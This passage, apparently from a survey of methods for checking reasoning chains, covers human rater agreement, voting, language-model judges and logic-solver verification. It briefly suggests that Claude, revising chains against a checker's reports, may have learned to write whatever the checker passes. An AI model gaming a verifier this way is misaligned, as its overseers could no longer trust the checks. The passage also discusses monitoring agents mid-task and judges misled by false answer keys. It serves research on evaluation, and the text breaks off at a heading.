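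The same pattern appears outside science. *How2Everything* (2026) had people read instructions for everyday procedures and list any critical failures. Their agreement (alpha) was only 0.307 on where the first failure occurred but higher on whether there was one, so the researchers used the yes-or-no verdict.

Two raters who blame different steps still agree that the chain fails, so their disagreement doesn't affect the all-steps-must-hold score. It matters more to anyone who wants to train a model on the location of the first error or test whether a judge can find it.

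In the pilot, raters also judged the coherence of each solution and classified its errors. They gave the same coherence verdict in 92% of cases, so the question barely distinguished between solutions, and nearly three quarters of the error labels fell into two categories. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions.

### How the physics disputes were settled

The language models in the main study followed a fixed debate procedure. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each solution, GPT-5.5 argued against its verdict, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the solution separately. Claude then read everything, including that separate label, and gave a final verdict. GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions, so it helped judge its own work in those cases.

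When the physicists and the models disagreed, the lead author chose the label without seeing which side had proposed which. He also consulted newer models. His decisions set the labels of 42 of the 237 solutions (18%), including 16 of the 24 that had a right answer but a false step. The labels therefore depend most on one person's judgement for solutions whose errors an answer key can't catch.

Hiding the source of each label prevented the lead author from automatically favouring the physicists or the models. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that access to the reference answers could still have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reached the right answer.

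The main study also provides little evidence of how often physicists agree with one another, because almost every solution had only one human reader. The physicists produced 204 complete sets of labels for 198 solutions, some of which the researchers later excluded.

### How two early projects chose and checked their raters

Two older projects strongly influenced how researchers collect step labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), raters saw a GSM8K problem, the reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. This could be either incorrect information or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer.

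Applicants for the rating work first took a test of four solutions in which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. To pass, they had to find that mistake in at least three of the solutions, and 21 of the 91 applicants did. The researchers then gave 20% of the training problems to two raters each and removed the work of four raters who agreed with others less than 75% of the time, which made up 21% of the labels.

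After some raters were removed, the rest agreed on the first incorrect step in 92% of solutions, with a kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues note that this agreement is slightly overstated, because they measured it on the same problems they had used to decide which raters to remove.

In the final evaluation, raters saw only solutions with correct final answers, and they judged only whether each solution as a whole was correct. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was just 0.34. The percentage is close to the earlier one, but chance agreement is much higher here, because two raters who pass nearly every solution will agree most of the time, while two who pick steps at random seldom pick the same one.

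If both raters objected equally often, the 87% and the 0.34 imply that each objected to about 11% of solutions. Both objected to about 5%, and only one objected to another 13%. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a fairly clear mistake, but errors in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle.

The rule for combining two raters' judgments can change the measured error rate more than the difference between models does. Uesato and colleagues report that their best model had reasoning errors in 3.4% of its right-answer solutions, averaged over raters. The rate is 6.8% if a solution counts as flawed when either rater objected, and 0.0% if both had to object, because the two raters never objected to the same solution.

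Some of the raters' objections were odd. In one problem about two people catching sea creatures, a rater rejected a correct solution because it had a blank step before the final answer. The researchers say they would have accepted it.

Lightman and colleagues built a much larger dataset, PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 labels on solutions to competition maths problems. To join the main phase, raters had to label 30 test questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Each later round included 10 to 20 test questions, which the researchers used to remove raters whose work had got worse and to write training material about common mistakes.

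Lightman and colleagues showed their raters the correct final answer but no reference solution. They wanted the answer to help raters notice their own misunderstandings, but worried that a full solution would bias raters towards one method.

Their labels also measure more than validity. The instructions told raters to label a step negative unless it was correct, reasonable in context and contained only calculations that were easy to verify. A step that met these conditions was positive if it made progress and neutral if it didn't. A valid step could therefore be labelled negative because its calculation was too hard to check, and anyone using the labels to measure validity would count that step as an error.

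### What untrained readers notice

Most people who read a chain of thought haven't been trained or tested as raters. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one chain each. Each chain gave reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some chains had no planted errors, and each of the others had one kind. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

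| Chain | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% |
| Missing a key premise or step | 39.4% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% |
| Contains an invented detail | 66.3% |

A gap in the reasoning is hard to notice because there is no false sentence to spot. This matters a lot for validity scoring, since a missing premise is a common reason a conclusion doesn't follow.

Participants who agreed with the chain's verdict were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement discourages scrutiny. But finding an error could also have led participants to reject the verdict, since they answered the question about errors first. Confident wording also reduced detection, and the evidence for a causal effect is stronger in this case because the researchers assigned the wording at random.

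Trained raters could probably do better than these numbers, because moral questions are unusually open to dispute and the study tested what people notice in ordinary reading, without asking them to check each sentence of the chain.

### Do people's own derivations pass?

Researchers often use human-written reasoning as the standard for judging a model's reasoning. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, tested that standard on P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems with derivations written by people. Each step states a conclusion and cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on.

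The problems come with their premises already translated into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A language model translated the conclusion of each human step and was told to keep any mistakes. The logic solver Z3 then checked whether the statements cited in each step entailed its conclusion. A derivation passed if it established what the problem required and every step passed.

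Of 386 derivations, 202 (52.3%) passed. Z3 could check 1,305 of their steps, and in 230 of them the conclusion didn't follow from the cited statements. Ansari and Liza rechecked those 230 against all the original premises, and 191 passed. They read the other 39 themselves.

| Why the step failed | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong citations | 191 | A step concludes that some German politician sat in two parliaments. It cites the premise about the parliaments but not the one that says he was a German politician. |
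| Human mistake | 21 | A premise denies that a Harry Styles song is all three of these: classical, something Max listens to, and from the 12th century. The step concludes that it isn't from the 12th century. |
| Translation error | 11 | The step says that Wildfeed is a program. The formal premise treats "Wildfeed" as a property, but the translation treats it as the name of an object. |
| Annotation error | 7 | The text says that Bob is a businessman. The dataset's formal version says only that he is a business person. |

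A rater who relied on world knowledge would probably miss the mistake in the Harry Styles step. The song obviously isn't from the 12th century, but the premise is only that the three descriptions aren't all true, which leaves open which one is false.

Ansari and Liza warn against reading 52.3% as a measure of how well people reason, and the breakdown supports them. Ling and colleagues' definition allows a step to draw on the whole context, which would make the 191 steps with bad citations valid and raise the share of checked steps that pass from 82% to 97%. The 21 human mistakes can affect at most 21 derivations, or about 5% of the total.

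The true number of mistakes could be higher. The language model produced no usable translation for 143 steps, and Z3 never checked another 66, mostly because they cited a step missing from the published derivation. Some steps may also have passed wrongly. In a hand check of 50 passing steps, four had translations that didn't match the original sentence.

A larger problem was that the dataset's formal premises often didn't entail its answers. Before checking any derivations, Ansari and Liza found this in 354 (46%) of the 763 problems that had a definite answer and formal annotations a program could read. They excluded those 354 problems, so the 386 derivations come from the cleaner part of the data. When a model disagrees with a reference like this, the reference may well be wrong.

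### How rater errors add up

Even a rater who wrongly rejects only 2% of valid steps will fail about 33% of flawless 20-step chains, if the mistakes are independent. A rate of that size is plausible. In the evaluation by Uesato and colleagues, the two raters disagreed on about 13% of solutions, with only one objecting. If all those objections were mistaken, each rater wrongly failed about 6.5% of solutions on average. That is a little over 1% per step for six-step solutions, roughly the average length in their training data.

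Missed errors have the opposite effect, but they rarely cancel out the false alarms. Imagine 1,000 chains of 20 steps, of which 800 are flawless and 200 contain one invalid step. A rater has a false-alarm rate of 2% and misses 30% of invalid steps:

- Of the 800 flawless chains, 534 pass and 266 fail.
- Of the 200 flawed chains, 41 pass and 159 fail.

The rater judges about 57% of the chains valid, although 80% actually are. Of the 425 chains the rater marks invalid, 63% contain no errors. This happens even though the rater labels about 98% of the steps correctly.

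### Voting

Collecting several ratings of each step reduces false alarms. Suppose three raters make independent mistakes, each with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Suppose also that each catches 70% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones, which is close to what Park and colleagues found for contradictions and omissions. The result depends on how many objections it takes to fail a step:

| Rule for failing a step | Flawless 20-step chains wrongly failed | Obvious errors caught | Subtle errors caught |
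|---|---|---|---|
| One rater works alone | 33% | 70% | 40% |
| At least two of three object | 2% | 78% | 35% |
| Any of three objects | 70% | 97% | 78% |
| All three object | 0.02% | 34% | 6% |

A majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms but catches slightly fewer subtle errors, because it will usually miss an error that most raters miss. Adding raters makes this worse, and a majority of five would catch only about 32% of the subtle errors.

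Real raters don't make independent mistakes, because they read the same instructions and have similar gaps in their knowledge. If a rule is ambiguous, all three may misread it in the same way. Voting is therefore likely to help less than it does in the table.

The result can also depend on whether raters vote on each step or on the whole chain. Suppose one rater fails step 3, another fails step 7, and a third passes everything. The chain passes if they vote on each step, because every step gets a majority, but it fails by two votes to one if they vote on the whole chain. Raters often agree that there is an error but disagree about where it is, so such cases will be fairly common. Voting on the whole chain seems better for the strict score, although it doesn't identify which step to fix.

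Voting is labour-intensive. *ProcessBench* (2024) reduces the work by starting with three people, which is enough for clear cases. If they disagree, it adds more until three agree or five have taken part.

### Adjudication, experts and stopping early

Adjudication takes less work than voting because a senior person reviews only the disputed cases. It also exposes mistakes that only one of the two raters caught. But it can't correct mistakes that both raters made, and it makes the hardest labels depend on one person. It would be useful to have a second adjudicator settle a sample of the same disputes and to report how often the two adjudicators agree.

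When raters disagree because they don't know the subject, the best remedy is to use experts, but experts are expensive. Yeadon and colleagues ran short of resources and left about a quarter of their solutions without a human label. Labelling the olympiad proofs for Pandit and colleagues took more than 500 hours and three rounds of review. Experts also disagree about conventions, such as whether an abandoned idea counts as an error, and knowing more physics won't resolve those disagreements.

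Labelling only the first error saves time because raters can stop once they find one. It also avoids arguments about inherited errors. In PRM800K, it replaced an earlier procedure in which raters spent much of their time on long, repetitive solutions. But if a rater wrongly marks an early step as an error, labelling ends and any real error later in the chain goes unrecorded. Raters must also give the error's exact location, which is what they agree on least.

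Clear default rules take almost no effort to write, but they have to suit the purpose. *PHANTOM RECALL* instructed raters to mark an error when they were unsure and the reasoning seemed insufficiently justified. The physics raters, by contrast, marked only false claims. Raters could agree closely under either rule, but they would fail many chains under the first that they would pass under the second. High agreement shows that raters applied a rule in the same way, which they can do even when the rule is unsuitable.

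### Dropping the disputed chains

Some projects remove the chains that raters can't agree on. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a set of science and logic solutions, three people looked for the first wrong step in each. If all three still disagreed after two rounds of cross-checking, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 15% of solutions over the whole process.

Dropping disputed chains gives cleaner labels, but it can change the results. In REVEAL, 18.5% of the 1,002 retained chains contained a logical error. The rate for the full set could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the 224 disputed chains contained one, to 33%, if all of them did.

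The disputed chains are also unlikely to be typical, because a longer chain has more chances to contain a disputed step. The REVEAL chains that were set aside averaged 3.8 steps, compared with 3.4 for the others. With chains of hundreds of steps, removing every chain that has a disputed step might leave almost none.

Jacovi and colleagues avoided part of this loss by publishing the disputed chains separately, with each rater's labels and written reasons, so other researchers can study the disagreements or apply a different rule. But the team tested automatic judges only on the retained chains, which human raters had found easier to agree on, so a judge's score is probably higher than it would be on the full set.

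## Can language models and logic solvers judge the steps instead?

A model can write reasoning chains far faster than people can check them, so researchers have tried to automate the checking. One approach is to ask a language model whether each step holds. This works with any step, but the model may misjudge it. The other approach is to translate the steps into a formal language and test them with a logic solver. The solver is very reliable at logic, but it checks only the translation, which may be wrong.

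### One verdict per chain or one per step

The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to show it a whole chain and ask whether the reasoning is correct. In 2023 this hardly worked. Ling and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on chains from six sets of problems, with 50 valid and 50 flawed chains from each. The model accepted 97% of the valid chains and 93% of the flawed ones.

They then had the model write numbered steps that cite their premises, and asked it about each step separately. A chain passed only if every step passed.

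| What GPT-3.5 saw | Valid chains accepted | Flawed chains caught |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chain | 97% | 7% |
| One step and everything before it | 66% | 48% |
| One step and only the premises it cites | 85% | 54% |

Judging steps separately caught many more flawed chains, but when the judge saw everything before the step, it also rejected a third of the valid ones. With the irrelevant premises removed, it accepted more than half of those. The gain varied a lot with the task. Judging steps with only the relevant premises caught 84% of flawed chains on GSM8K, but only 6% on a task of joining the last letters of several words, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

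Asking the same question repeatedly helped less. On one set of arithmetic problems, going from one vote per step to ten raised the share of valid chains accepted from 86% to 92%, but the share of flawed chains caught rose only from 38% to 40%. As with human raters, voting does little to catch errors missed in most of the votes.

Jacovi and colleagues found a similar advantage for separate verdicts when they tested four language models on REVEAL. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect chains, here out of 100. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that label with the share of chains in that class it finds.

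| Judge | One verdict on the whole chain | Step verdicts combined |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 41.5 | 54.4 |

About 80% of these chains were incorrect, so a judge that rejected every chain would have scored 44. Three of the four models scored lower than that when they gave a single verdict.

These scores don't measure logic alone, because a chain also counted as incorrect if Wikipedia paragraphs didn't fully support its facts. When the models judged only whether a step followed from the earlier ones, PaLM-2-L scored 77.6 and the other three scored between 59 and 69. All four leaned towards calling steps correct. A much smaller model, trained to decide whether one short text entails another, was the best at checking a step against a Wikipedia paragraph, with 88.4, but the worst at judging inferences, with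 47.3.

Mukherjee and colleagues reported gains of 6 to 16 percentage points from premise-only checking, but individual results varied more widely. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on GSM8K, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Giving GPT-4o the reference premises instead of the ones it had found made almost no difference on MATH, so its remaining mistakes came mainly from judging the steps.

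Showing GPT-4o only the premises increased false alarms more in MATH solutions with right answers than in the GSM8K results given earlier. It labelled 98.6% of steps correctly when it saw all the preceding text, and 91.8% when it saw only the premises. If those rates applied to valid steps and the mistakes were independent, a flawless 10-step chain would pass 87% of the time with all the preceding text but only 43% of the time with the premises alone. A method can improve average accuracy on steps and still cause the strict test to reject more valid chains.

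### Olympiad proofs

Judges looked much better by 2025, at least on older tests. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding first errors on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues had experts label.

The second test differs from the first in several ways. Its problems are harder, and stronger models wrote the solutions. Most problems ask for a proof or some other open-ended answer, so a judge can't rely on recognising the correct final number. The labels are also stricter, because a step fails if it isn't sufficiently justified.

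Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges. The table shows some of their scores. Each score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect items, as in ProcessBench.

| Judge | Labelling every step | All-steps verdict | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
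| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The weakest judges accepted nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, but here it found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed solutions.

The all-steps verdict is the easiest of the three tasks for every judge in the table. A judge can correctly fail a flawed solution by objecting to any one step, even if it hasn't found the mistake. Hard2Verify also counts steps that inherit an error as incorrect, so a flawed solution often contains several incorrect steps.

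Even a score of about 90 may not be enough when flawless solutions are rare. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the solutions, and the experts found only 4 of them correct throughout. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 90% of the flawless solutions and 90% of the flawed ones. On average it would pass 3.6 of the 4 flawless solutions and 6.8 of the 68 flawed ones, so about two thirds of the solutions it passed would be flawed.

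Letting a judge reason for longer helped. The step-labelling score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 on its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 on its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made little difference. Voting had also done little to help GPT-3.5 catch flawed chains.

The wording of the task also mattered, but its effect varied by judge. Pandit and colleagues tried asking for a label on every step and took the first one marked wrong as the error, instead of asking for the first error directly. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6.

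These scores are from October 2025, and newer models do better. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini label each Hard2Verify solution eight times and counted a step as incorrect if any run labeled it incorrect. This caught about 90% of the incorrect steps. But it also combines the false alarms from all eight runs, and their own method was partly meant to reduce false alarms.

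### Rewriting a proof before judging it

Barkallah and colleagues first turn the proof into modules. Each module contains its premises, a conclusion and an argument for that conclusion, all in ordinary language. The method has four stages:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules. It can then compare the result with the original and repair any differences.
2. The model checks each module by itself. It sees the premises and conclusions of any other modules that the argument uses, and assumes that those modules are correct.
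3. The model reviews all the objections and drops those that are too minor for the chosen level of strictness, such as typos. For Hard2Verify, it also works out which original steps the remaining objections apply to.
4. The whole process runs several times, and an objection from any run counts.

One olympiad solution shows why rewriting a proof can help. An early result shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. Much later, a lemma uses this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} has mixed signs but doesn't contain the negative of either number. A reader can easily miss the difference when the two claims are pages apart. The rewritten proof puts the earlier result beside the argument that uses it, and the judge caught the mistake.

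On Hard2Verify, the method caught about as many incorrect steps as judging the original text directly, but with 28% fewer false alarms per solution after eight runs. Judging the original steps one at a time did worse than the full method, with or without the rest of the solution in view. So the completeness of each module's argument seems to matter, not just its length.

The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, both the new method and direct judging still missed about 40% of the known errors. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may have been real mistakes that the authors hadn't noticed or mentioned.

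A smaller test used 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems from their own research and referee the solutions. The referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, the new method found 66% of them and direct judging found 54%. About the same share of each method's objections matched a referee's. More runs raised the new method's detection rate to 71% and barely changed that of direct judging.

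If a model rewrites a proof before judging it, it may assess a better or worse proof than the author wrote. For example, the rewrite might fill a gap without mentioning it. Barkallah and colleagues got worse results when they left out the comparison between the rewritten proof and the original.

The 21 research proofs that Sun used came from an earlier round of First Proof. GPT-5.4 got an average of 16 right when it judged each whole proof at once, while the strict checker and the sentence-by-sentence method each averaged 18. A judge got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step.

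However, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that the model had learned from public discussion of the problems. Asking for flaws may also work better than asking whether a proof is correct. Twenty-one proofs are too few to settle the matter, especially when the solutions are online.

### Showing the judge the answer

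Researchers who test judges usually have an answer key, and they often give it to the judge. To measure how this changes the verdicts, Yeadon and colleagues prompted eight language models to find the first false step in each of the 237 physics solutions, both with and without the reference answer. The prompt with the answer stated that it was known to be correct, but that a solution could reach it through a false step.

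Here is how some of the judges did without the answer:

| Judge | Solutions with a false step that it flagged | Clean solutions that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% |

Weak judges aren't always too lenient, then. DeepSeek V4 Flash would come first in a ranking by errors caught, although it flagged almost everything.

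With the answer in view, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. This measure is the mean of two rates, the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean solutions passed, so random guessing scores 0.5. The improvement looks substantial, but it depended heavily on whether the solution's own answer was right:

- When the final answer was wrong, the share of solutions flagged rose by 0.299, or about 30 percentage points.
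- When the final answer was right but a step was false, the share flagged went from about 52% to 44%. The change was −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to +0.030.

The second result comes from only 24 solutions, and the interval includes zero. It gives no evidence that the answer helped with these solutions, but it doesn't show that it did harm.

The likely explanation is that the judges were partly checking the answer. If a solution ends in 12 and the key gives 15, a judge can tell there is an error without reading the steps. If the two answers match, comparing them doesn't help find a false step. A program that only compared the two answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this data, higher than the average judge with the key, but it would have missed all 24 solutions with right answers but false steps.

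The judges improved less at locating the error than at detecting that there was one. They identified the step with the error in 38% of flawed solutions, up from 26%. They also placed more flags after the true first error, as they might if they were working backwards from the wrong answer.

To test this explanation, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the judges false answer keys. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, the prompt presented each solution's own answer as the certified one. The share of solutions flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true key and 0.389 lower than with no key. In 177 cases, a judge had earlier found the exact first error without a key. Given the false key, the judges passed the solution in 98 of those cases (55%), compared with two when given the true key.

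The effect also worked in the other direction. For 50 solutions that the reference labels marked as sound, the researchers gave the judge a wrong answer as the certified one, and the share flagged rose by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge reported an error in a step in the middle of the solution, not in the final answer.

Better judges were no less vulnerable to a false answer key. When given one, Fable 5 flagged 19% of the solutions with wrong answers, down from 83% without a key, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 27%, down from 84%.

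False keys also occur outside experiments, since some of the official answers to these physics questions were faulty. If a model reaches the same faulty answer, a judge given the key may well approve the steps that led to it.

It is reasonable to give a judge a reliable answer key, and someone who only wants to find as many flawed solutions as possible should probably do so. But the score then reflects both step checking and answer checking. Researchers who use such a judge to study how often right answers rest on bad reasoning may find too few cases, because the judge is less likely to flag errors when the answer matches the key. That would make step validity and answer accuracy look more closely related than they are. A fair test of step judging should withhold the answer and report results separately for chains with right and wrong answers.

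### Judging a step without seeing what comes next

Yeadon and colleagues also had the judges read the solutions one step at a time, without the key. For each step, a judge saw the problem and the solution up to that point, and a solution failed if the judge flagged any step. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly below the 0.637 for judges that saw the whole solution. The judges located 20% of first errors exactly, down from 26%.

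This seems to contradict the results from GPT-3.5 and REVEAL, where separate verdicts did better. One difference is that current models are better at judging a whole solution. GPT-3.5 accepted almost every whole chain, so nearly any alternative would have caught more errors. Another difference is that the physics judges saw everything written before the step, a setting in which GPT-3.5 also did much worse than when it saw only the cited premises.

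Later steps can also help reveal earlier errors. An impossible result in step 9, such as a negative mass, may lead a reader back to a wrong sign in step 4 that had looked harmless. False alarms also add up across steps, although Fable 5 still passed 97% of the clean solutions when it read them this way.

Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much each mattered. It is most relevant to people who want to monitor an AI agent while it works. Their judge has to decide before the chain ends, so they shouldn't rely on scores from tests in which the judge saw the finished solution.

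### Handing the logic to a solver

A confident tone or a familiar-looking answer can sway a language-model judge but not a solver. In the study of human derivations in the last section, the problems came with their premises already in formal logic. Ordinary chains of thought aren't written that way, so a language model has to translate them before a solver can check them.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that does this for each step in turn:

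1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic. It reuses the names and relations from earlier steps and adds new ones where necessary. If repeated attempts fail, the system marks the step "untranslatable".
2. The solver Z3 checks whether the step contradicts the statements accepted so far. If so, the system marks it "contradiction".
3. Otherwise, Z3 checks whether those statements entail the step. If they do, the step passes.
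4. If the step is neither contradicted nor entailed, the language model proposes missing premises from the question, a supplied document or common sense. The system translates these too, discards any that conflict with the accepted statements, and has Z3 check again. If the step still doesn't follow, the system marks it "ungrounded".
5. As an optional last check, a language model judges whether the added premises are acceptable.

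The chain is valid if the system can find a consistent set of premises that entails every step.

Their main example asks whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. The second step of the chain is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." In symbols, the relevant accepted statement and the new step are

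birthYear(Charlie) = 2005

age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

We can do Z3's contradiction test by hand by checking whether both lines can be true together. They can, for example if Charlie's age is 10, so there's no contradiction.

We test for entailment by checking whether the first line can be true while the second is false. It can, so the step doesn't yet follow. The solver treats "Age" and "birthYear" only as labels, and nothing so far connects them, so Charlie could have been born in 2005 and be 40 in 2023.

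The language model then supplies a premise from common sense, which is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. For every person x and year y,

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

For Charlie in 2023, this gives an age of at most 2023 − 2005 = 18. A counterexample would now need an age both above 18 and at most 18, which is impossible, so the step is entailed and passes.

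Now suppose the step had been "Charlie is at most 15". By Feng and colleagues' own formula, the added premise doesn't contradict this claim, although they write that it does. An age of 15 satisfies both the premise and the claim. An age of 17 satisfies the premise but not the claim, so the claim doesn't follow. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as the fact that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

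The system rejects a contradicted step immediately, but if a step merely doesn't follow, the language model can try to make it follow by adding another premise.

### Cheap premises

Logic alone puts almost no limit on which steps a language model can make valid by adding a premise, because the model could propose the step itself as the premise. For example, if the step is "Charlie is at most 15", adding that same statement as a premise entails the step and is consistent with everything accepted so far. This works for any claim that doesn't contradict the accepted statements.

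A premise that repeats the step it supports is sometimes acceptable. In the example, the first step restates facts from the question, and its supporting premise is identical to it. This is acceptable because the question contains those facts, but Z3 cannot check that. A language model, or a person who reads the list of premises, therefore still has to make the important decision of whether to accept the premise.

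Almost all of the system's passes depend on these additions. Feng and colleagues tested it on chains by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared it with a version that adds no premises:

| Questions | Chains that pass with added premises | Chains that pass without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3% | 2.9% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% |

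A language model rated most of the added premises as good. On the tax questions, it rated 94% of the premises from the supplied text as supported and 84% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. But a chain may need several premises, and if five common-sense premises each had an independent 84% chance of being acceptable, all five would be acceptable only about 42% of the time.

The pass rates are hard to interpret without human labels for the steps. Claude answered 80% of the tax questions correctly, but only 15% of its chains passed. Either most of its explanations had gaps, or the system rejected many good ones. The most common failure was "ungrounded", which could mean that the step had no support or that the language model didn't find existing support.

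Feng and colleagues used right answers as evidence that the system works. On ProofWriter, 94% of the chains that passed had right answers, compared with 76% of all chains. On BioASQ, the figures were 84% and 81%. Neither comparison measures how many of the rejected chains were actually invalid.

They also gave Claude the system's reports so that it could revise the failed chains. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45% to 60%, while answer accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. The revised chains may have been better argued, or Claude may have learned to write in a way that the system could translate and support more easily.

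### When the translation is wrong

A solver checks only the formula, so a small translation error can reverse its verdict. If the language model had translated "at most 18" as "less than 18", the valid step about Charlie would have failed, because he could be exactly 18. If it had translated "at most 15" as "at most 18", the invalid step would have passed.

In the audit of human derivations, 92% of a sample of passing steps matched their translations. At that rate, all the translations in a ten-step chain would be right only about 43% of the time, if the errors were independent.

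In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to separate translation errors from reasoning errors. Their system translates each chain into two programs in the logic language Prolog, one directly and one after a language model has restated each step more strictly to bring out hidden assumptions. If the two programs differ on what a step claims, or if an apparent error disappears after a harmless change such as renaming a variable, the system treats the problem as a translation error.

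For each remaining step, the solver first checks whether the premises are consistent, because contradictory premises entail everything. It then looks for a case in which the earlier premises are true and the step is false. Such a counterexample is more useful to a reader than a score alone because it shows exactly how the step could fail.

Cui and colleagues pass a chain if all its steps hold in at least one of the approved translations. This protects good chains from a single bad translation, but it also makes flawed chains more likely to pass. If each of two translations had an independent 10% chance of hiding a particular error, there would be a 19% chance that at least one hid it. Comparing the translations should catch some of those cases.

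Comparing two translations of a step won't catch a misreading that both share. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, receives more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has now. GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into 250 pennies and added them. The arithmetic was correct, and the language-model judge missed the mistake. If two translations both counted the quarters as pennies, they would agree and the step would pass.

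### Reasoning that doesn't fit the logic

Some steps have no good translation. Ling and colleagues say that moral reasoning and words such as "likely" are hard to express in program code, which is one reason they kept their chains in ordinary language. When Feng and colleagues had Claude revise its failed chains, it produced fewer unsupported and contradictory steps but about as many translation failures as before.

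Logic solvers have trouble with steps that are only probable. In the argument that Taco Bell gets more visitors than Roy Rogers because it has many more restaurants, the conclusion follows only if the solver is given a general premise, such as "a chain with more restaurants always has more visitors", which is false. The system rejects a sensible inference if the premise is left out, and accepts it on false grounds if the premise is added. A language-model judge can decide that the evidence is good enough, although another judge may set a different standard.

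Mathematics seems better suited to formal checking, and proof assistants such as Lean can verify a complete proof mechanically. But Lean can check only what someone has written in its language, and Barkallah and colleagues note that its libraries don't yet cover all of modern research mathematics. Cui and colleagues chose Prolog over Lean because they wanted to check chains from many fields without building a formal library for each.

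Even with an accurate translation, Lean would check only whether a step is valid, not whether the author justified it well enough. A step that the author justified only with "clearly" might take half a page to prove formally.

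## How does the score relate to answer accuracy?

Part of the relation between the score and answer accuracy follows from logic alone. If everything in the question is true, every step follows from the question and the steps before it, and the last step answers the question, then the answer must be true, because each step in turn follows from true statements.

With a correct answer key, every valid chain that finishes therefore has a right answer. The chain-validity rate can't be higher than answer accuracy, and the gap between them is the share of chains that reach a right answer through at least one invalid step:

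accuracy = share of valid chains + share of flawed chains with a right answer

A model's chain-validity rate can't be higher than its answer accuracy, but it can be any amount lower. For example, a model that gets 70% of its answers right could have a chain-validity rate anywhere from 0% to 70%.

### What breaks the guarantee

Several things can produce a valid chain with a wrong answer:

- The chain uses a false fact. If the judge assumes that outside facts are true, the chain about Texas and California is valid and its answer is wrong. Under that rule, the chain-validity rate can exceed accuracy.
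- The model misreads the question. GPT-3.5 did this in the problem from Ling and colleagues about Melanie's pennies. Every step can follow from its reading, but the answer comes out as 313 instead of 63.
- The key is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues had to correct the official answer to 14 of the 79 physics questions in their main study. A model that reasoned perfectly on all 79 would have scored about 82% against the original key.
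- The chain never gets to the answer. It may stop early, or the model may write a series of valid steps and then pick an option that doesn't match them.
- The judge makes mistakes. The guarantee covers chains that are valid, not chains that a judge has passed. A judge who accepts nearly everything can report a validity rate well above accuracy.

The guarantee also requires each step to strictly follow from what came before. If a judge passes steps that are only likely, a chain can pass and still end in a false answer.

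### Both scores for the same solutions

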